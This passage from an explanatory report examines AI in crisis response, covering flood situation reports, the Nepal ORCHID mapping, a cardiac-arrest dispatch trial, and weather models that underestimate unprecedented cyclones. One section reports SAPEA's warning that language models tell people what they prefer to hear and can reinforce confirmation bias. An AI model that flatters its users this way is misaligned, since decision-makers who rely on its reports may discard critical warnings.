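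Four people cannot read even 570 messages in two hours, so a language model condenses them into a short situation report, and a display combines the report with the map. An uncoloured street on the map can mean either that somebody checked it and found no damage or that nobody has checked it.

A shared display can still help organisations that have never worked together. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Coordination Mechanism in Crisis Management*, Margherita and Comes (2026) propose that AI should also track how the organisations' tasks depend on each other. In the town, the buses cannot leave until a crew has cleared the bridge, and the ambulances need the same bridge at the same time. If software spotted the clash early, the organisations could settle it before their vehicles reached the bridge. Margherita and Comes support their proposal with a framework and illustrative examples rather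 than a trial.

Someone still has to interpret the picture, including anything an AI system flags as unusual. SAPEA gives this job to people because they know the place and can judge whether a source is credible. It says that people evaluate sources better than current AI systems do, but the work it cites for this dates from 2015, before today's language models. Its case for local knowledge seems stronger. For example, if nobody recorded that the man who has just called about the levee used to maintain it, a model can't take that into account.

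### The ORCHID deployment in Nepal

In spring 2015, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Nepal. ORCHID (2015), a research project of the universities of Southampton, Oxford and Nottingham, reported that its researchers supported the disaster-response charity Rescue Global with maps of where people needed aid. Zooniverse, a platform where volunteers classify images for researchers, described the work at the time.

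The satellite company Planet Labs provided images with a resolution of about five metres per pixel. The team cut images covering 13,000 square kilometres, mostly around Kathmandu and westward toward the epicentre, into small tiles. About 25 students and staff from Oxford and Rescue Global looked through all the tiles in a couple of days. They rated how strong the evidence of a settlement was in each tile and, because clouds covered some of the ground, how much of the tile they could judge. The images were taken before the earthquake, so they showed where people lived but not which buildings had fallen.

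A program then combined the answers using Bayesian statistics, giving more weight to reliable people. Suppose one tile in five contains a settlement, so the odds are 1 to 4. Ana answers "yes" on 90% of the tiles with a settlement and on 10% of those without, so her "yes" multiplies the odds by 9. Ben and Carl answer "yes" on 60% of the tiles with a settlement and on 40% of those without, so a "no" from either multiplies the odds by 40/60. If Ana says yes and the other two say no:

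odds = 1/4 × 9 × 40/60 × 40/60 = 1

The tile has a 50% chance of containing a settlement, whereas a majority vote would have ruled it out. The program can estimate how reliable each person is from the pattern of agreement across many tiles, without an answer key. It is weakest when people make the same mistake. If everybody overlooks the same kind of stone roof, the program will count their agreement as evidence that they are right.

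The most useful step came afterwards, when the team compared its map with the more detailed one that volunteers for the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team were drawing, which did not yet cover the whole area. The team identified two high-priority towns that no other crisis map had covered. In effect, it had searched for inhabited places from which the response had no information, and the officer needs to do the same for the low streets.

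SAPEA's later case study describes a much larger system, in which software also filtered, classified and located incoming reports and fed them into a shared display called the Augmented Bird Table. The software ran on laptops in an improvised control centre, so it needed little outside infrastructure. Rescue Global's operators said it helped them deliver aid faster. Under time pressure, they let the software draft a plan and then improved it. They also used it to check whether a plan's assumptions were still true. That check comes closest of anything in the case study to supporting sense-making, because it prompts people to revise their account of the situation. But the operators had to adapt their way of working to the software, and SAPEA lists teaching AI to be a good team member among the unsolved problems.

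SAPEA states that the deployment "helped save a number of lives in Nepal", without giving a number or a comparison. Nick Jennings, who led ORCHID, was in the working group that wrote the report. Zooniverse wrote that it was too early to tell what impact the work had had. There is better evidence that responders used the maps. ORCHID quotes Sir Chris Harper, a senior NATO officer, as saying that commanders used the products to deploy search-and-rescue and medical teams.

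Showing that the maps saved lives would require knowing where the teams would have gone without them. Another agency might have reached the two towns the same afternoon, and a team that drives to one town can't help in another. No agency would withhold a map from half a country for an experiment. But a coordinator could list the next five destinations before opening a new map and again afterwards. Researchers could then count how many destinations changed and find out what the teams found there.

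### Maps of damaged buildings

A damage-mapping model compares images from before and after a disaster. Its developers train it on pairs of images in which people have labelled each building, for example as intact, damaged or destroyed. The model then calculates a probability for each label for every building in new images.

SAPEA concludes that AI can assess damage from satellite images effectively, but its chapter on performance gives no error rate or delivery time. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure. In a town of 10,000 buildings where 500 have collapsed, a map that marks every building as intact is 95% accurate but finds none of the collapsed ones. A rescue team needs to know what share of the collapsed buildings the map finds, and what share of the buildings it marks as collapsed really are. It also needs to know which kinds of damage the images cannot show, such as a collapsed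 ground floor, which can leave a building looking almost unharmed from above.

Faster analysis has limited benefit because satellite images usually take at least a day to arrive, and clouds can delay them further. After an earthquake in Ecuador in 2016, Zooniverse volunteers checked each of the first 1,300 images at least twenty times within two hours, and a damage map was ready two hours later. A model that did all this in four minutes would save less than four hours, and a single cloudy morning can delay the images by longer than that. Drones avoid much of the wait. However, SAPEA reports that civil protection agencies still mostly look at raw photographs and video from their drones, although research has shown that software can identify damage and victims in such images.

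Newer systems use language models to connect the steps. *GeoFaham* (2026) describes one in which a coordinating program splits a request among specialised programs. Listing the clinics in a flooded area requires one program to outline the flood and another to find the clinics inside the outline. If the first step fails and returns an empty map, the second program may report that the flood has reached no clinics, and the officer would take this as good news.

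*GeoFaham* guards against this by starting the second step only after the first has produced a registered result that passes a check. A log records failures and unfinished steps. The system can therefore distinguish a finding of no clinics from a missing flood map. It would be much harder to catch a flood map that has the right format but shows the water on the wrong side of the levee.

### A trial with emergency dispatchers

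It is difficult to study how a machine's output informs people's judgement in a disaster, but researchers have tested this in an ordinary emergency, cardiac arrest. Up to 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospital go unnoticed during the first emergency call, according to the 2025 review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. This should be a favourable case for AI, since developers can train it on many past calls and hospital records can show which judgements were right.

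Researchers in Copenhagen built a tool that analyzed emergency calls in real time. A neural network transcribed the calls, and a classifier then predicted from the text whether the caller was describing a cardiac arrest. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the classifier gave no explanation for its predictions.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the tool. When the tool suspected a cardiac arrest, the trial randomly determined whether the dispatcher received an alert. The main outcome was the share of confirmed arrests that dispatchers recognised. The trial also measured how quickly they recognised them and how often they guided callers through resuscitation, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial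 Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, a review of such studies.

Dispatchers recognised 93% of cardiac arrests (296 of 318) when they received the model's alerts and 90% (304 of 336) when they didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet the model on its own had detected 85% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers working without it.

Part of the explanation is that the comparison included only calls the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised nine in ten of those arrests anyway. In the group without alerts, they missed 32 arrests, so even a perfect response to the alerts could not have helped them recognise many more. Fewer than one alert in five concerned a real cardiac arrest, another example of the base-rate problem. The tool also gave no reasons for its alerts, which might have helped dispatchers tell the true ones from the false ones.

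The tool is older than today's language models, so the trial doesn't show what a current system could detect. It is still useful because it measured what the dispatchers did. The 2025 review cites an analysis of 108,607 past calls from Copenhagen as evidence that machine learning has "clear potential" here. Running a model on old recordings can show which calls it would have flagged, but not how dispatchers would have responded during a live call.

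### How a summary can preserve an early mistake

A dispatcher deals with one call at a time, but the duty officer depends on a summary of many messages. Such summaries are often poorly written even without AI. SAPEA cites research that called humanitarian situation reports "fundamentally confused". A language model could produce a more readable report in seconds.

Suppose the farmer's message gets through the filter and joins 199 others from the area. Of those, 190 mention water in cellars or blocked drains. A summary that ranks topics by how often they occur would open with cellars and drains and probably leave out the farmer's message.

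Frequency is the wrong measure here. A report is useful for choosing between two explanations if it is much more likely under one of them than under the other. Water in a cellar is about equally likely whether the levee has failed or the drains have blocked, so 190 such reports barely change the odds. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 5% chance that the levee has failed, which is odds of 1 to 19, and that drains running backwards are twenty times as likely if it has. After the farmer's message the odds are:

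1/19 × 20 = 20/19

The summary omits a message that raises the chance of a levee failure from 5% to just over 50%. SAPEA says more generally that training on human feedback tends to reduce the variety of a language model's output, which is a problem in crises because extreme and unusual cases are especially important.

The mistake can then grow as later reports repeat it. Suppose the model reports at one o'clock that the crest has passed and that a gauge is probably broken. At two o'clock it receives that report along with new messages, and it omits "probably" from the next report. By three o'clock the claim has appeared in three reports, and the mayor's office treats it as well established, although all three repeat one guess.

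The officer's questions can make this worse. If the officer asks a language model for signs that the crest has passed, it can list dozens of genuine ones. Asking what people would be seeing if the levee had failed would take no longer and would bring up the farmer. SAPEA warns that language models adapt too closely to what people prefer to hear and can create echo chambers. Together with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, this could lead decision-makers to discard important reports. These findings come from general research, because SAPEA found little on language models in crises. They make the danger plausible but do not measure how often it occurs in an operations room.

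Paulus and colleagues (2022), in *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management*, ran an experiment on how experienced practitioners handled biased data in a simulated epidemic. Analysts failed to correct the data even when they had noticed the bias, because they put quick results first. Decision-makers then relied on the analysts' reports, and confirmation bias helped keep the early conclusions in place. The study was exploratory, and a simulation cannot reproduce the stakes of a real epidemic. Still, it suggests that a label warning that data may be incomplete would not be enough, since these analysts left biases uncorrected that they already knew about.

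It also shows that people can commit to a mistake without AI. A tired clerk might drop the farmer's message too. The fair comparison is therefore between an operations room with the software and the same room without it, where most of the 3,000 messages go unread.

### Comes's argument for AI that keeps accounts open

Comes (2024) makes the most detailed argument that support for sense-making needs a different kind of design. In ordinary planning, she argues, people take longer over decisions with larger consequences; a city may discuss a new flood barrier for ten years. In a crisis, people have to make decisions of similar weight within hours, and under that pressure they tend to concentrate on what is close and immediate. Many of their choices are also irreversible, so the usual advice to design AI for small steps that people can undo often does not apply.

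Like SAPEA, she objects that most models of automation assume a single operator. If software selects what firefighters, council staff, the power company and neighbours with boats each see, it influences how they understand the situation, even when people make every decision. An agency that automates the collection and analysis of information may lose touch with the place it is trying to help.

In *Sensemaking AI*, Comes (2026) turns this into a research programme. She reviewed 101 papers on "human-centred AI", a field that aims to design AI around people's needs and values. In 66 of them, the AI supported a single decision-maker, and only 22 dealt with systems that serve several people together. Explainability came up in 45 papers and human control in far fewer. The review is limited because Comes coded the papers alone and searched for the field's own label, which would miss studies of emergency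 teams that do not use it.

She proposes three changes. First, automation should leave people room to reinterpret events. When a situation becomes unclear, a system should fall back to a lower level of automation, slow down, show where its information came from, invite disagreement and return the decision to people if necessary. Second, she wants control over whole networks of people and machines. If a flood map feeds a route planner that feeds the bus dispatch, a "circuit breaker" should stop the chain before one bad map sends every bus the wrong way. Third, systems should state their value assumptions so that people can change them. At midnight the town's priority may be to protect as many cellars as possible, and by two o'clock it may be only to get people out.

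Paper maps and human clerks also shape what people notice, but ten clerks would probably overlook different messages, whereas ten agencies that use the same model may all overlook the same one. A more practical objection is that people may die if responders slow down when the water is rising. The fallback also depends on the system detecting that the situation has become unclear, which is hard for a model facing unfamiliar data.

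### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Several features could help the officer notice that an account no longer fits. The evidence for them differs a good deal.

| Feature | On the levee night | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marked gaps | The map shades streets that nobody has checked | Zooniverse's helpers rated how much of each image they could judge, but nobody measured the effect on decisions |
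| Source trails | Each sentence in the report links to the original call | *GeoFaham* registers each intermediate result, and Comes proposes showing people where information came from |
| Checks on assumptions | An alert appears when the bridge in the evacuation plan closes | Rescue Global's operators used such checks in Nepal, with no comparison group |
| Explanations | The system shows why it flagged a call | Many studies exist, mostly with one person and one system |
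| Rival accounts | The report lists evidence for both a passed crest and a failed levee | A proposal that follows from Comes's call to invite disagreement |
| Fallback to slower work | Automatic summaries stop and staff read the original messages | Comes proposes it without a test |

A simulation could test most of these features without putting anyone at risk. Researchers could give many teams the same stream of messages, with a wrong explanation early on and the farmer's report hidden in the middle. Some teams would work without AI, some with an ordinary AI summary and some with an AI summary that sets out competing explanations. The researchers would measure how long each team took to abandon the wrong explanation. They would also need a second scenario in which the first explanation was right, because a system that constantly raises doubts could just as easily lead a team to abandon a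 correct explanation.

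## Why do AI systems struggle when a situation is new?

A system can fall back to slower, more careful work only if it detects that the situation has changed. Many AI systems cannot do this reliably. Training adjusts a model to minimise its average error on past data, but a model with a small error on past data can behave in almost any way on new kinds of data.

The point can be put exactly. Each training example is a pair (x, y), where x is what the model receives, such as a river height, and y is the outcome, such as the number of flooded houses. Call the mix of situations and outcomes behind these examples the distribution P. Training looks for a model f with a low expected error:

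R_P(f) = E_P[L(f(x), y)]

Here L measures how wrong a single prediction is, and E_P is the average over P. Under distribution shift, the pairs met in use come from a different distribution, Q, and the error that matters is R_Q(f). A low R_P puts no limit on R_Q unless something else connects the two. If river heights above 4 metres never occur under P, changing every prediction above 4 metres would leave R_P the same. Training therefore gives no reason to prefer the right predictions there.

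### The flood above the levee

Suppose the river town has records of many floods. The river stayed below 4 metres in all of them, and about 50 houses flooded for each metre of river height. A model learns this rule from the records. One spring the river reaches 5.5 metres, and the model predicts 50 × 5.5 = 275 flooded houses. But the levee is only 5 metres high, so the river pours over it and floods 4,000 houses.

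A different rule, which predicts 50 houses per metre up to a height of 5 metres and 4,000 houses above that, would have fitted the records equally well. Recording more floods below 4 metres would never help anyone choose between the two rules. An engineer could choose immediately by checking the height of the levee on a drawing.

An average score can hide the problem even when the test data include such a flood. If the model is off by 5 houses in 199 floods and by 3,725 in one, its average error is about 24 houses, which a council might find acceptable.

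### Four causes of failure

In the levee case, the model failed because the river height was outside the range of its training data. A model can also fail on ordinary inputs if the relationship between input and outcome changes. Suppose the river stands at 3 metres, as it does most springs, but the bank gives way because animals have burrowed through it. The model predicts 150 flooded houses, and the true number is 1,500. In the notation above, P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x). The 5.5-metre flood changes P(x), how often each situation occurs, while the burrows change P(y | x), how likely each outcome is in a given situation. SAPEA notes that climate change and other human activity alter such patterns over time, and that the response to a crisis may alter them too. For instance, fewer calls come from the low streets once the town has evacuated them, so a model that estimates damage from calls would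 give a lower estimate even if the damage were the same.

The model can also be too confident in a wrong estimate. If past floods all lay close to the line of 50 houses per metre, it might predict 275 houses for a 5.5-metre flood, give or take 15. A careful statistician would widen that margin a little, but would still be assuming that the line continues. The model would do less harm if it reported that it had no basis for an estimate.

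The goal a system was built for can also stop matching what people need. The council may have wanted a count of flooded houses to plan repairs, but on the night of the flood the duty officer needs to know who can't get out without help. Even if the count were perfect, using it to send boats would put an estate of 200 houses whose residents all have cars ahead of a nursing home that counts as one building. More data would not correct this, because the model would still be counting houses rather than identifying people who need help.

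### Why a model's confidence can mislead

In symbols, a model is calibrated if, for every probability p:

Pr(event | forecast = p) = p

Calibration compares a model's predicted chance of an event with how often the event happens, averaged over a particular set of cases, so calibration on past data does not guarantee calibration on new data. Suppose that in 1,000 past cases where the river began to fall after a high crest, the levee failed in 20. A model that gives a 2% chance of failure in such cases is well calibrated. If a month of rain then soaks the bank, a condition the model has no data on, and the real chance rises to 30%, the model will still give 2%.

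SAPEA warns that current models may be overconfident, especially when their data have shifted, and cites machine-learning research from 2017 onwards. Developers can often correct a model's probabilities by comparing them with recent outcomes, but this requires many outcomes, and few are available in a crisis.

Another approach is to add a detector, a program that compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm if the input looks unfamiliar. The simplest kind checks whether each value falls within the range seen in training. It would flag a river height of 5.5 metres, because no earlier flood exceeded 4 metres. It would miss a new combination, such as a river at 3.9 metres on a night when the pumps have failed, if the two had happened before only separately.

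A stricter detector could draw the tightest boundary around all past combinations and flag everything outside it. That works with two measurements but fails with thousands. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) cites research arguing that with so many variables, new data very probably fall outside such a boundary. The alarm would then go off on ordinary days. Practical detectors use something in between, such as the distance to the most similar past cases or how much several models disagree. Somebody has to set a threshold, and because real surprises are rare, most alarms will probably be false.

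A detector that inspects only inputs cannot discover the burrows in the levee, because the river height, the rainfall and the date all look normal. The burrows change the outcome that follows from those inputs. To detect that change, the system needs data on the outcome, which is not available until the water arrives. Disagreement among models is also a weak signal if they all learned from the same records and share the same gap.

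### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) study "gray swans", events that are physically possible but so rare that the records contain no example. Researchers can't easily test a model on storms that have never happened, so Sun and colleagues created a gap in the training data by removing strong storms, then tested the model on real ones.

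The researchers used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, and the ERA5 record of global weather from 1979 to 2015. Air pressure at the centre of a cyclone falls as the storm strengthens, so they treated a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics as a sign of a Category 3 or stronger storm. They built five training sets and trained five copies of the model on each, with different random starting settings. They tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, roughly Category 5.

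| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of the strongest storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About as good as with the full data |
| No strong cyclones | The quarter of the data with a strong cyclone anywhere in the tropics | Storms stalled or weakened |
| None in the western Pacific | Data with a strong cyclone there | Storms there intensified, and 3 of 13 forecasts were about as good as with the full data |
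| None in the North Atlantic | Data with a strong cyclone there | Storms there intensified, but less accurately than with the full data |

The random set rules out the explanation that the model had too little data overall. A model trained on a quarter less data did well as long as the data still included the strong storms.

Without them, the forecasts consistently underestimated how strong storms would become. When a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the predicted storm strengthened for about a day, until the real pressure neared 988 hPa, and then almost stopped. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the model forecast that it would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023, but this version of the model forecast only a moderate Category 3 hurricane.

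Running many forecasts did not expose the error. Sun and colleagues ran five copies of this version of the model on 20 storms, each from 51 slightly different starting conditions, and none of the 5,100 forecasts reached the lowest pressure observed. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. A forecaster who estimated the chance of a Category 5 storm by counting forecasts would have put it close to zero. The usual scores did not reveal the error either, because the model was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks.

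A range check might have failed here too, because the reduced training data still contained plenty of pressures below 988 hPa from winter storms in the middle latitudes. A detector that looked only at the global range of pressures would have classed Lee as familiar. But those winter storms draw their energy from a different source than tropical cyclones do and have a different relationship between pressure and wind, so they did not help the model forecast a tropical cyclone.

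Encouragingly, a model trained without strong Atlantic storms could apply some of what it had learned from Pacific storms, even though its inputs implicitly encode location. Whether a situation is new to a model therefore depends on whether a similar process occurs anywhere in its data, and local records are a poor guide to that.

The experiment covers only one type of hazard and one model, which Sun and colleagues chose because it was public and took little computing power to train. They expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because they learn in much the same way, but they did not test this. The gap between Category 2 and Category 5 was also wider than a forecaster would normally face. Real training data include Category 5 storms, so a record-breaking cyclone would exceed them by less.

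SAPEA reads the study more favourably in places. It cites the study for "advances" in predicting gray swan cyclones that may also apply to other extreme weather, and for growing abilities in transfer learning. The model's partial success between oceans supports the claim about transfer learning. But the main finding was that the model failed on storms stronger than any in its training data, and Sun and colleagues say novel learning strategies are still needed. SAPEA also cites the study as saying that AI forecasts beat the best conventional models "by up to 10 days", but Sun and colleagues wrote that AI models do better *for* up to 10 days, meaning in forecasts up to 10 days ahead. Elsewhere, SAPEA fairly summarises the study as showing that reliability declines under unprecedented extremes.

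### Forecasts of record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested already trained models on real events instead of retraining one. For each patch of land and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, the period most of the models were trained on. They then collected every case that broke one of these records in 2018 or 2020. In 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring patches in the same heatwave or storm.

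Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with the European centre's high-resolution physics-based model. The AI models were generally better over the whole year, but the physics-based model was better at forecasting record-breaking weather at nearly all lead times, most clearly a few days ahead. Choosing only the days when a record was broken could favour a model that forecasts records too often, so they also compared cases in which both the physics-based model and an AI model had forecast a record. The physics-based model was better in those cases too.

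The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. This would be expected if the forecasts had a ceiling near the old record, because a temperature forecast that stays at the old record is off by the full margin. Zhang and colleagues describe this ceiling as an implicit soft cap.

The AI forecasts in both weather studies failed in a fairly regular way, although Sharma and Pursiainen claim that AI may become unpredictable in novel conditions. The forecasts stayed too close to what the training data contained. A forecaster who knows this can expect the real event to be worse than forecast, but cannot tell by how much. Failures may be easier to predict in weather than in other fields, because the quantities are familiar and only their size is new.

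Part of the bias may also come from the models' training. All three give a single forecast, and such models commonly learn by minimising the squared error. Suppose a wind peak of 40 metres per second will hit one of two towns, with equal chances, and the other will stay calm. A forecast that places the peak in one town is right half the time and otherwise has a total squared error of 40² + 40² = 3,200, so its average is 1,600. A forecast of 20 for both towns always has a total squared error of 20² + 20² = 800. Training therefore favours the blurred forecast, although neither town will have a wind of 20. *Machine Learning (ML)–Physics Fusion Model Outperforms Both Physics-Only and ML-Only Models* (2025) lists this effect as one of two main reasons AI models make typhoons too weak. The other is that ERA5 is too coarse to show the structures that matter.

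Newer models avoid the blur by producing many sharp forecasts instead of one average. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, from October 2026, revisits the question by testing such models on 178 cyclones. In 2025 their advantage over the European centre's physics-based ensemble was larger around cyclones than for the world as a whole. If they did well only on ordinary weather, one would expect it to be smaller. But the models still underestimated peak winds, and their ensembles had calibration errors.

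This is a good reply to the view that AI weather models cannot handle extremes, but a weaker one on novelty, because the test included every storm that reached hurricane strength, and the training data held many such storms. Rare and unprecedented events pose different problems, as larger ensembles show. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that can produce up to 1,000 forecasts at once, and reports that such ensembles capture rare events better than the usual 50. If a model gives an outcome a 0.5% chance in each forecast, 50 forecasts will include it at least once only 22% of the time, whereas 1,000 will do so more than 99% of the time. But additional forecasts don't help if the model can't produce the outcome at all, as with the 5,100 forecasts from the model without strong cyclones.

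### Chest scans during COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers had to build models during the crisis itself. SAPEA cites systematic reviews that covered more than 700 AI models for the COVID-19 response, including some meant to recognise the disease in chest scans. The reviewers rated the vast majority of the chest-scan models as having a high risk of bias, which means that flaws in the studies probably make the models look more accurate than they are. The rating does not mean that anyone observed the models failing on patients.

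One flaw was that developers often took scans of infected patients from one place and scans of uninfected patients from another. Suppose all the positive scans come from hospital A and all the negative ones from hospital B, and the two hospitals' scanners leave slightly different marks on the images. A model that recognises the scanner will classify every scan in the test set correctly without detecting any disease. When hospital A starts to use it, every patient tests positive. This is a changed relationship, because the link between scanner and infection existed only in the collected data. A detector would not flag the scans, because they look like the training examples.

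SAPEA also mentions small, unrepresentative datasets and models that fitted the quirks of their training data and were used without proper independent tests. Patients from wealthier backgrounds were often over-represented, so the models worked less well for others. Much of this was poor research practice that would have caused problems even with a familiar disease. The crisis made it more likely, because nobody had an archive of COVID-19 scans in early 2020 and hospitals wanted help within weeks. The episode is old evidence about today's medical AI, but it is still relevant to the next unknown disease, for which there will also be no archive at the start.

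### Why one financial crisis teaches little about the next

A shortage of examples is harder to overcome when each event differs from the last. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argue that severe financial crises are typically both rare and unlike one another. They expect AI to do well at the everyday supervision of banks, where data are plentiful, rules are mostly fixed and mistakes do little harm, but they see particular dangers in using it to keep the whole financial system stable.

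A typical member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. Pooling forty years of records from 38 members would give about 35 crisis years, but this helps less than it might appear because many of those years belong to the one crisis that began in 2008.

Danielsson and Uthemann accept that crises have common causes. Banks borrow heavily, everybody tries to save themselves under stress, and nobody can see who is exposed to what. But these causes are too general for a supervisor to know where to look. The 2008 crisis spread mainly through risky American home loans that banks had bundled into complex securities. The banks kept the safest and the riskiest slices, and their models of those slices were poor. Records of these holdings existed beforehand, among an enormous number of other signals, but only the crisis revealed that they were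 the ones to watch. Training on earlier crises would not have led a model to give them much weight.

The relationships also change when somebody acts on them, because people, unlike the river in the town's flood model, react. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. If a regulator finds that banks with a certain ratio of loans to deposits tend to fail, and limits that ratio, banks will rearrange their books to stay below the limit, and the ratio will stop predicting failure. A rescue has similar effects, since bankers who have seen the state save one bank will behave differently before the next crisis.

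Finally, the authorities don't know their exact goals in advance. They can easily state a general goal, such as preventing the failure of important banks. But they decide which banks to save, at whose expense and under what political conditions during the crisis, based on facts and interests that become visible only then. A machine can't learn such a goal from past interventions if the goal was different each time.

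This argument is theoretical, and one step in it is close to circular. Danielsson and Uthemann say that crises must surprise the authorities, who would otherwise have prevented them. But officials may see a danger and lack the power or the will to act, so a crisis could happen even after a model gave a correct early warning. The argument about scarce and shifting data doesn't depend on that step and seems stronger.

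People also struggle when a situation is new. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

### What could make AI systems better at handling novelty?

The most direct remedy is to supply knowledge that the data lack. A hydraulic model that includes the height of a levee can predict that water will flow over it, even if this has never happened. The best evidence for this approach is that the physics-based model did better on record heat, cold and wind. Combining physics-based and machine-learning models is also promising. *Machine Learning (ML)–Physics Fusion Model Outperforms Both Physics-Only and ML-Only Models* reports that a combined model did better on typhoons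 than either kind alone.

It is less clear whether adding physical laws to a learned model will help with unprecedented events. In a real cyclone, the inward force from the difference in pressure roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating air. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre. But the version trained on the full data broke it about as badly as the version trained without strong cyclones, and still forecast the strongest storms much better. The missing examples therefore seem to matter more than the missing law. Physics-based models also depend on somebody entering the right facts, such as the burrows in the levee, which a drawing would not show.

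When the training data contains no examples of an event, giving rare events more weight doesn't help, but researchers can try to create examples. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. By making small changes to the starting conditions in a weather model, they produced a storm that turned west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had done in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such storms could become training data. Sun and colleagues consider physics-based simulations a safer source than generative AI models, because nobody has shown that generative models can create realistic extremes beyond those in their own training data. With either source, people have to think of the type of event first, so these methods are better suited to simulating a larger flood than a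 kind of crisis nobody has imagined.

SAPEA recommends combining AI with conventional models in a mixed ensemble. The benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If two unbiased forecasts have errors of typical size σ and a correlation of ρ between them, the typical error of their average is:

σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces the error by only about 3% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, but by about 23% if the correlation is 0.2. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models tended to go wrong on the same events, so adding a physics-based model to an average of AI forecasts should help more than adding another AI model. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports a substantial gain from adding its AI model to a weighted average of other forecasts.

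In a crisis, however, the average may be the least useful result. If the learned model predicts 275 flooded houses and a hydraulic model predicts 3,900, the average is about 2,090, which is far from both predictions. The officer would do better to see both numbers and ask why they differ. A large gap between models built on different principles is also a better sign of unfamiliar conditions than disagreement among models that use the same data.

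Transfer learning adapts a model trained on plentiful data to a place or task with little. The town could start with levee failures from around the world and adjust the model to its own river. Along with the transfer between oceans, Dubai's 2024 rainfall supports this approach. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines that rainfall, which had no precedent there. Zhang and colleagues report that GraphCast predicted it well, possibly because similar extremes had occurred in other regions. Adaptation can be incomplete, though. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* found that even after further training on more detailed data, two models kept a distribution of storm strengths close to that of ERA5, which has weak winds.

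General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are the most serious challenge to the idea that AI must fail when a situation is new. Their training data cover engineering manuals, disaster inquiries and accounts of levee failures from many countries, so an event that is new to the town's flood model may resemble events in that data. If asked to check the forecast of 275 houses, a general-purpose model might well look up the levee's height and report that the river has risen above it. SAPEA's evidence on detecting disinformation also shows that larger language models generalise better than smaller ones, which often fail on novel data, though the larger models' performance still declines with unforeseen events. That research dates from 2023 and 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since.

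### What ARC-AGI-3 can show about unfamiliar situations

The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests of how well AI systems adapt to new problems. Its ARC-AGI-3 test places a system in small, game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things and watching the results. People can solve all the environments, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% when the Foundation released the test in March 2026. Later systems may score higher.

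A high score would count against the view that AI systems can only repeat patterns from their training. The test is meant to reward a system for exploring an unfamiliar environment, forming an idea of how it works and revising that idea when it proves wrong. This resembles Weick's account of sense-making, in which people learn what is happening by acting. But success by a general-purpose model wouldn't make a flood model or a chest-scan classifier any better at handling cases unlike its training data.

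Learning by trial is also much harder in a crisis than in the test. In a game, each move produces an immediate response, so a player soon discovers a wrong idea about the rules. The duty officer who sends the buses north may not find out until morning whether the road was passable, and by then other causes will have affected the outcome. A player can also use moves just to see what they do. The officer can't open the floodgate to find out which streets it drains into, or undo a decision to send a crew to a bank that then collapsed.

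Each environment in ARC-AGI-3 has an aim set by its designers, which the player has to discover. On the night of the flood, opening the gate might save the low streets but put three farms under water. The residents, the farmers and the hospital downstream may each want something different, and exploring the river will not reveal which of them the town should put first.

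## What happens when machines decide without people in unexpected conditions?

Waiting for a person's approval has costs too. Suppose the river town's floodgate could close by itself, but the council requires the duty officer to approve it first. The officer takes ten minutes to answer, and the river floods two more houses in each of those minutes, so asking costs 20 houses. It also has a benefit, because the officer sometimes notices that a closed gate would trap water inside the town and flood 300 houses. Roughly, asking is worth the delay if:

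(p − q) × W > h × T

Here p is the chance that the machine's own choice is wrong, and q is the chance that it is still wrong after a person checks it. W is the damage from a wrong choice, h the damage per minute of delay and T the delay in minutes. On an ordinary spring night, p might be 5% and q 1%. The check then saves 0.04 × 300 = 12 houses on average, but 20 are lost to the delay, so the gate should close by itself. On the night of the levee failure, p might be 40% and q 20%, and the check would save 60 houses. But the town has to know p to use this rule, and p is hardest to estimate when the situation is new.

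Some harms spread too quickly for people to check decisions usefully. Sharma and Pursiainen, who are generally wary of full automation, accept it for balancing loads on a power grid within milliseconds and for stopping electrical failures from spreading, provided that designers have built in safeguards. They also point out that people make worse decisions in a crisis. Unlike machines, which do not tire or panic, people under stress make more misjudgements, notice fewer things and tolerate less complexity.

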